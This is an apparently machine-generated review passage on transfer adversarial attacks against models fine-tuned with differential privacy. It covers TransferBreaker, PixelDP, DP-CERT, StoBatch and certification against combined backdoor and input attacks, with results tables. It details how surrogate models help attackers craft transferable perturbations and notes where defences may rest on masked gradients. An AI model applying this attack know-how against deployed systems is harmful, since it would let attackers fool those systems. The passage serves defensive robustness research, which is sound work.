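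More fine-tuning data did little to reduce errors under attack. Nafez and colleagues increased the amount of Polish speech from 30 to 1,000 hours for two of the models. Accuracy on clean recordings kept improving, but the error rate under attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%.

They also propose a defence, TransferBreaker. During fine-tuning, the owner alters recordings to fool the public model and trains the target to transcribe them correctly. To first order, this lowers the target's loss in the direction an attacker would choose using the public model, which turns the target's gradient away from the public model's. The owner also alters other recordings using a mixture of the two models' gradients, and adds a penalty that keeps the features of an altered recording close to the public model's features for the clean one. The average error rate under attack fell from 92.6%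 to 27.8%, while the rate on clean recordings rose from 16.4% to 18.9%.

An owner could in principle add the first part of this defence to DP-SGD. Each altered recording depends only on one record and the public model. The owner can combine its gradient with that of the original recording and clip the result to length C, so one record still contributes no more than before and the privacy budget stays the same. Whether the defence would still work with the clipping and noise is unknown.

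### How much a closer surrogate gains

An attacker who knows about the defence can fine-tune a surrogate the same way. Nafez and colleagues compared such attackers on targets trained with TransferBreaker. The figures are word error rates in percent.

| The attacker has | Polish, Whisper | Polish, wav2vec2 | Portuguese, Whisper | Portuguese, wav2vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
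| The public model only | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| A surrogate trained on other data | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| A surrogate trained on the target's data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The target's own weights | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

The surrogate trained on the target's data differed from the target only in its random seed, but attacks transferred from it still raised the target's error rate by about 8 to 9 points less than direct attacks did. The increase was between 75% and 80% of that from a direct attack.

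Having the target's data gained an attacker only about 4.5 points over having other speech in the same language. If the same result holds for private targets, keeping their training data confidential would hinder an attacker little. Knowing the training procedure gained far more, between 16 and 23 points, although this gain depends on the defence. TransferBreaker specifically suppresses attacks from the public model, so the low figures in that row don't describe an ordinary fine-tuned target.

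A private target would differ from its surrogate in the noise added for privacy as well as in the random seed. This might widen the gap between transferred and direct attacks without weakening the transferred ones, as in the linear example.

### When the public features fit poorly

An attacker benefits from public features only if the owner can use them too. Xu and Chen studied what happens to private fine-tuning when the public and sensitive data differ. In their theory, each of two classes has one feature vector, u₁ or u₂, of equal length and at right angles to the other. The sensitive data has the same vectors rotated by an angle θ, so that u₁ becomes cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂. Their upper limit on the loss after T steps has the form

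e^(−aT) · L(θ) + (an error from limited data) + (an error from privacy noise),

where a is positive and L(θ), which reflects the loss at the start of fine-tuning, increases with θ. If L(θ) exceeds the loss of a network with random weights, pretraining can be worse than none.

The angle appears only in the first term, which shrinks as training continues. More steps could therefore compensate for a poor start, but at a fixed privacy budget they require more noise, which raises the last term, so a mismatch harms private fine-tuning more than ordinary fine-tuning.

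Xu and Chen pretrained networks on upright images. They rotated the test images and used some for private fine-tuning and the rest for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rotation of the images | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 97 | 94 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70 | 59 | 51 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 66 | 43 | 37 |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet was the more accurate model on upright images but the less accurate one on images rotated by 45° or more. These figures measure accuracy on clean images, not how well attacks transfer. Xu and Chen don't report results for non-private fine-tuning on the same rotated images, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from privacy. Fine-tuning might work poorly even without noise, because it uses only a fraction of the 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

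Their theoretical setting does suggest how a mismatch could affect an attacker. Suppose the public model tells the classes apart by the direction u₁ − u₂, and the fine-tuned target has fully learned the rotated version. The cosine between these two directions is cos θ. An attack made on the public model would keep 92% of a direct attack's effect at θ = 22.5°, 71% at 45° and 38% at 67.5°. (θ is an angle between feature vectors, not the angle by which someone turns a picture, so these values can't be matched to the columns of the table.)

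If real networks behave similarly, public models help an attacker most in the same cases where they help the owner most. The MIRepNet results also suggest this. A direct test could use Bu and Zhang's set-up to train several private heads and one ordinary head on the same public encoder. Adversarial examples crafted with the ordinary head would then be tried on the private heads and on a second ordinary head trained on different data, to compare how often they succeed. Repeating this with less suitable encoders would show whether transfer falls along with accuracy.

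## Whether the privacy guarantee itself protects against altered inputs

The privacy guarantee of a model trained with DP-SGD doesn't cover adversarial examples. The guarantee concerns two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A transfer attack changes the image that the trained model classifies, not the training set.

For an image x and a label y, the privacy guarantee implies that

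Pr[f_D(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f_D′(x) = y] + δ,

where f_D is the model trained on D and the probabilities are over the randomness in training. The same holds for an altered image x′. But both sides of the inequality always contain the same image, so it puts no limit on how much the prediction can differ between x and x′.

Perfect privacy is compatible with any degree of robustness. For example, a classifier could ignore its training data and answer "8" if the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.001, and "3" otherwise. D and D′ give the same classifier, so it is perfectly private (ε = 0 and δ = 0), but brightening a black top-left pixel by 0.002 changes its answer. A classifier that always answers "3" is just as private, and no attack can change its answer.

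A small privacy budget can make a weakness harder to repair. Suppose private training almost always produces a model that misclassifies an altered input x′. If the model classifies x′ correctly with probability p, adding one correctly labeled copy of x′ to the training set can raise that probability to at most e^ε p + δ, so the owner would need many such records to change the answer reliably.

Robustness to altered inputs doesn't make a model private either. Bu and Zhang cite two 2019 studies in which adversarially trained models were more vulnerable to privacy attacks such as membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in the training set.

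### The same mathematics applied to pixels

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, apply the definition to images instead of training sets. In their method, PixelDP, the image takes the place of the database and its pixels take the place of the records. The network adds fresh random noise to the image, or to the output of an early layer, every time it makes a prediction. Let A_k(x) be the score between 0 and 1 that this noisy network gives label k, and E[A_k(x)] its average over the noise. PixelDP guarantees that

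E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x′)] + δ

for every label k and every pair of images x and x′ that differ by at most r in a chosen norm. Here ε and δ describe how strongly the scores depend on the image. They are unrelated to the privacy budget for training records.

The model predicts the label with the highest average score. No change of size r or less can alter a prediction k if

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · (highest average score of any other label) + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

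Suppose the top label has an average score of 0.75 and the runner-up 0.20, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The right-hand side of the condition is 2.718 × 0.20 + 2.649 × 0.01, or about 0.570. Since 0.75 is larger, the prediction is certified. An attacker can lower the top score no further than (0.75 − 0.01) / 1.649 = 0.449 and raise the runner-up's no higher than 1.649 × 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.340, so the order stays the same. With scores of 0.60 and 0.30, the right-hand side would be 0.842 and the prediction would not be certified, although it might still be robust.

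The certificate covers every change within r, including one crafted on a surrogate, so the owner doesn't need to know which surrogate or algorithm the attacker used. But the certificate applies to one image at a time, and it shows only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given r.

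### What the certificate costs

With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation that PixelDP needs is

s = √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ · r / ε,

where Δ is the largest change in the layer's output that an image change of length 1 can cause. If the network adds the noise directly to the pixels, Δ is 1. For r = 0.1 in L2, the example above then needs s = 0.62, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

At a fixed s, ε grows in proportion to r. The scores in the example satisfy the condition up to ε = 0.64, so the same noise certifies that image up to r = 0.128.

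Lecuyer and colleagues trained networks for different values of r, measured in the L2 norm, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The table shows their percentage accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset | No defence | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 70.9 | 44.3 |
| ImageNet | 77.5 | 68.3 | 57.7 | 37.7 |

The ImageNet model built for r = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% against L2 changes smaller than 0.09. An L2 change of 0.1, spread evenly over a 299 × 299 colour image, moves each value by only about a twentieth of one grey level out of 255. The certificates for L-infinity attacks were too weak to be practical.

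Predictions also take longer because the network can't compute its average scores exactly and has to estimate them from repeated runs. Certifying an image typically took 300 runs and 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single run. The estimate leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong, and more runs can reduce that chance.

In practice, the protection can extend beyond the certified radius. Under a direct Carlini-Wagner attack of L2 size 0.5, the undefended ImageNet model's accuracy dropped to 11%, while the PixelDP model built for r = 0.1 stayed above 60%. Lecuyer and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over 20 noise draws so that randomness wouldn't make the model look more robust than it was. Their main experiments include no transfer attacks.

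PixelDP does not hide training records, and Lecuyer and colleagues call it orthogonal to private training. DP-SGD can't produce a robustness certificate like PixelDP's, because it adds noise only during training, while PixelDP draws new noise for each prediction and averages over it. Xu and Chen argue that DP-SGD's noise can make a network more fragile.

### Training a private model to tolerate noise

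An owner can add noise at prediction time to a model that already has a privacy guarantee without using more of the privacy budget, because nothing done with the finished weights can weaken the guarantee. But the model must also classify noisy images well, and ordinary DP-SGD doesn't train it to do that.

DP-CERT, the method of Wu and colleagues, trains on each image and several noisy copies of it. It averages their gradients before clipping, which leaves the privacy budget unchanged. At prediction time, it uses randomized smoothing: the model classifies many noisy versions of an image and returns the most common label.

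Wu and colleagues compared DP-CERT with ordinary training and plain DP-SGD, applying the same smoothing to all three. The private models had ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.25, both in %, with smoothing noise of standard deviation 0.25. The DP-CERT figures are for its simplest version, whose only addition is Gaussian noise.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
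|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 83.6 | 89.3 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD | 98.1 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 53.2 | 89.7 | 3.3 |
| DP-CERT | 98.1 | 95.7 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 87.6 | 41.8 |

Private training alone raised certified accuracy on MNIST but lowered it on the other two datasets. Adding noisy copies raised it on all three. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised certified accuracy by 38. The true drop in clean accuracy is probably larger, because Wu and colleagues measured it without the smoothing that the certificate requires.

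They also tried replacing the random noise with adversarial changes. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.3% in the same setting, but did worse than random noise when the smoothing noise was larger. They recommend random noise because it takes much less computation.

The main experiments measure certificates, not transfer attacks, but the certificates can be compared with the size of known transferred examples. DP-CERT's average certified radius on MNIST was 1.26 with smoothing noise of 1.0, and the Carlini-Wagner examples that Boenisch and colleagues crafted on their ordinary network had a size of 1.20. If both groups used the same pixel scale, a DP-CERT model would provably withstand transferred changes of that size on many images. PGD examples with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 transferred far better, but they can reach an L2 size of 8.4, well outside the certified range.

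### Adversarial training with DP-SGD

An owner who doesn't need a certificate can use adversarial training instead. This doesn't affect the privacy budget either, as long as the attack on each training image uses only that image and the current weights.

Bu and Zhang did this on CIFAR-10, with the same public network as in their other tests. For adversarial training, they used attacks of 2/255 in L-infinity or 0.25 in L2. The table gives accuracy (in %) on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD. The private models have ε = 2, and the first column shows the ones whose settings they chose for robustness.

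| Attack | Private | Private, adversarially trained | Ordinary, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (L-infinity models) | 89.69 | 90.46 | 93.42 |
| L-infinity, r = 4/255 | 68.85 | 75.56 | 83.07 |
| L-infinity, r = 8/255 | 39.63 | 53.61 | 66.99 |
| None (L2 models) | 89.69 | 91.07 | 93.88 |
| L2, r = 0.5 | 71.99 | 70.54 | 71.22 |
| L2, r = 1 | 46.30 | 38.57 | 39.74 |

For L-infinity perturbations, adversarial training made the private model more robust without reducing its clean accuracy. The resulting model was still less accurate than an adversarially trained model without privacy, by 3 points on clean images and 13 points at r = 8/255.

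Adversarial training made the private model less robust against L2 attacks larger than those it had trained on. The tuning may explain part of this, because Bu and Zhang searched over both C and the learning rate for the private models without adversarial training but kept C fixed at 0.0625 for those with it.

These are measured accuracies under one direct attack. Bu and Zhang give no certificates and report no transfer attacks on these models.

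### Using one noise for both purposes

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) describes StoBatch, a training method designed to provide both privacy and certified robustness from related noise. StoBatch adds noise to the training images, the first hidden layer and the loss function, rather than to the gradients as in DP-SGD. It then crafts adversarial examples from the noisy images and trains on those as well. Each image stays in one fixed batch throughout training, which, according to the privacy proof, keeps the privacy budget from growing with the number of steps.

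At prediction time, StoBatch treats the noise in the image and the noise in the hidden layer as two PixelDP mechanisms. If the first alone certifies changes up to size κ and the second alone up to size φ, the combined certificate covers changes up to κφ / (κ + φ). For κ = 0.2 and φ = 0.3, the combined radius is 0.12. It is smaller than either individual radius because the composition rule adds the two mechanisms' ε values.

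On MNIST, with a privacy budget of ε = 0.2, StoBatch had 82.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of size 0.2, compared with 41.6% for SecureSGD, an earlier combination of DP-SGD and PixelDP. Phan and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1, so their 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 elsewhere in this comparison. On CIFAR-10, over a range of attack sizes and up to 2,000 attack steps, StoBatch averaged 45.3% accuracy and 42.6% certified accuracy, compared with 29.1% and 19.6% for SecureSGD. These figures are all for attacked images, so they don't show how much accuracy StoBatch loses on clean ones.

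The CIFAR-10 result should be read with caution. StoBatch's accuracy fell by only about 5 points when the attack grew tenfold, to the equivalent of 64/255, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarial training kept only 18% accuracy at 16/255 in Bu and Zhang's tests. In their main experiments, Phan and colleagues used four gradient-based white-box attacks and no transfer attack, so masked gradients could explain the high accuracy under attack. The certified figures need a separate check, because masked gradients couldn't explain a valid certificate.

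In a later comparison, Wu and colleagues reproduce published CIFAR-10 results for L2 certificates in which SecureSGD does better than StoBatch, reversing the earlier ranking. The change of norm may account for some of the reversal. TransDenoiser was the best of the methods before DP-CERT, which reached up to 2.5 times TransDenoiser's certified accuracy at the same privacy budget.

### Altered records and altered images together

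The privacy guarantee limits how much an attacker can change a prediction by adding or removing training records. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines this limit with noise added at prediction time to certify a model against an attacker who changes both the training data and the test image.

The simplest form of the idea adds the ε and δ values of two successive random steps. Suppose training has ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.005 for one added or removed record, and the noise at prediction time has ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.005 for image changes up to r. The totals are ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, as in the PixelDP example. If the average scores are again 0.75 and 0.20, no attacker can change the prediction by adding or removing one record and altering the image within r.

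Adding up single pairs of ε and δ is wasteful, however. A random procedure satisfies the definition for many pairs, and the 2026 paper uses all of them. Its *privacy profile* δ(ε) gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. Let p₁ be a lower limit on the top label's probability and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's. For one type of change, the prediction is safe if

max over ε of [e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε))] + max over ε of [e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε))] > 1.

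The first term is the lowest probability the top label can have after the attack. The second is the lowest probability that the model outputs a label other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the top label is still the most probable.

The gain can be large even for image changes alone. For Gaussian noise, this condition gives the same radius as the formula that Wu and colleagues use for smoothing,

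(s/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the PixelDP example with s = 0.62, a single value of δ certified changes up to 0.128. If 0.75 and 0.20 are the probabilities of the two labels, the formula certifies changes up to 0.47 with the same noise.

The paper applies its method to DP-SGD and to Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training records among many models and combines their predictions by vote, so each record affects only one model. It demonstrates certificates for both on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As with PixelDP, these certificates cover transferred examples within the certified radius without requiring a separate attack.

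With DP-SGD, the probabilities in the certificate are averages over both training runs and prediction noise, so estimating them requires training many models. If the owner trains them all on the same records and releases their combined answers, the privacy losses add up, so a small ε for each run doesn't guarantee a small ε for the whole system.

In a transfer attack, the attacker changes no training records, so the two training sets being compared are identical and the certificate only has to cover the change to the input. Private training adds no protection against that change. For given p₁ and p₂, the certified radius depends only on the noise at prediction time, so it is the same whether the training ε is 0.1 or 100.
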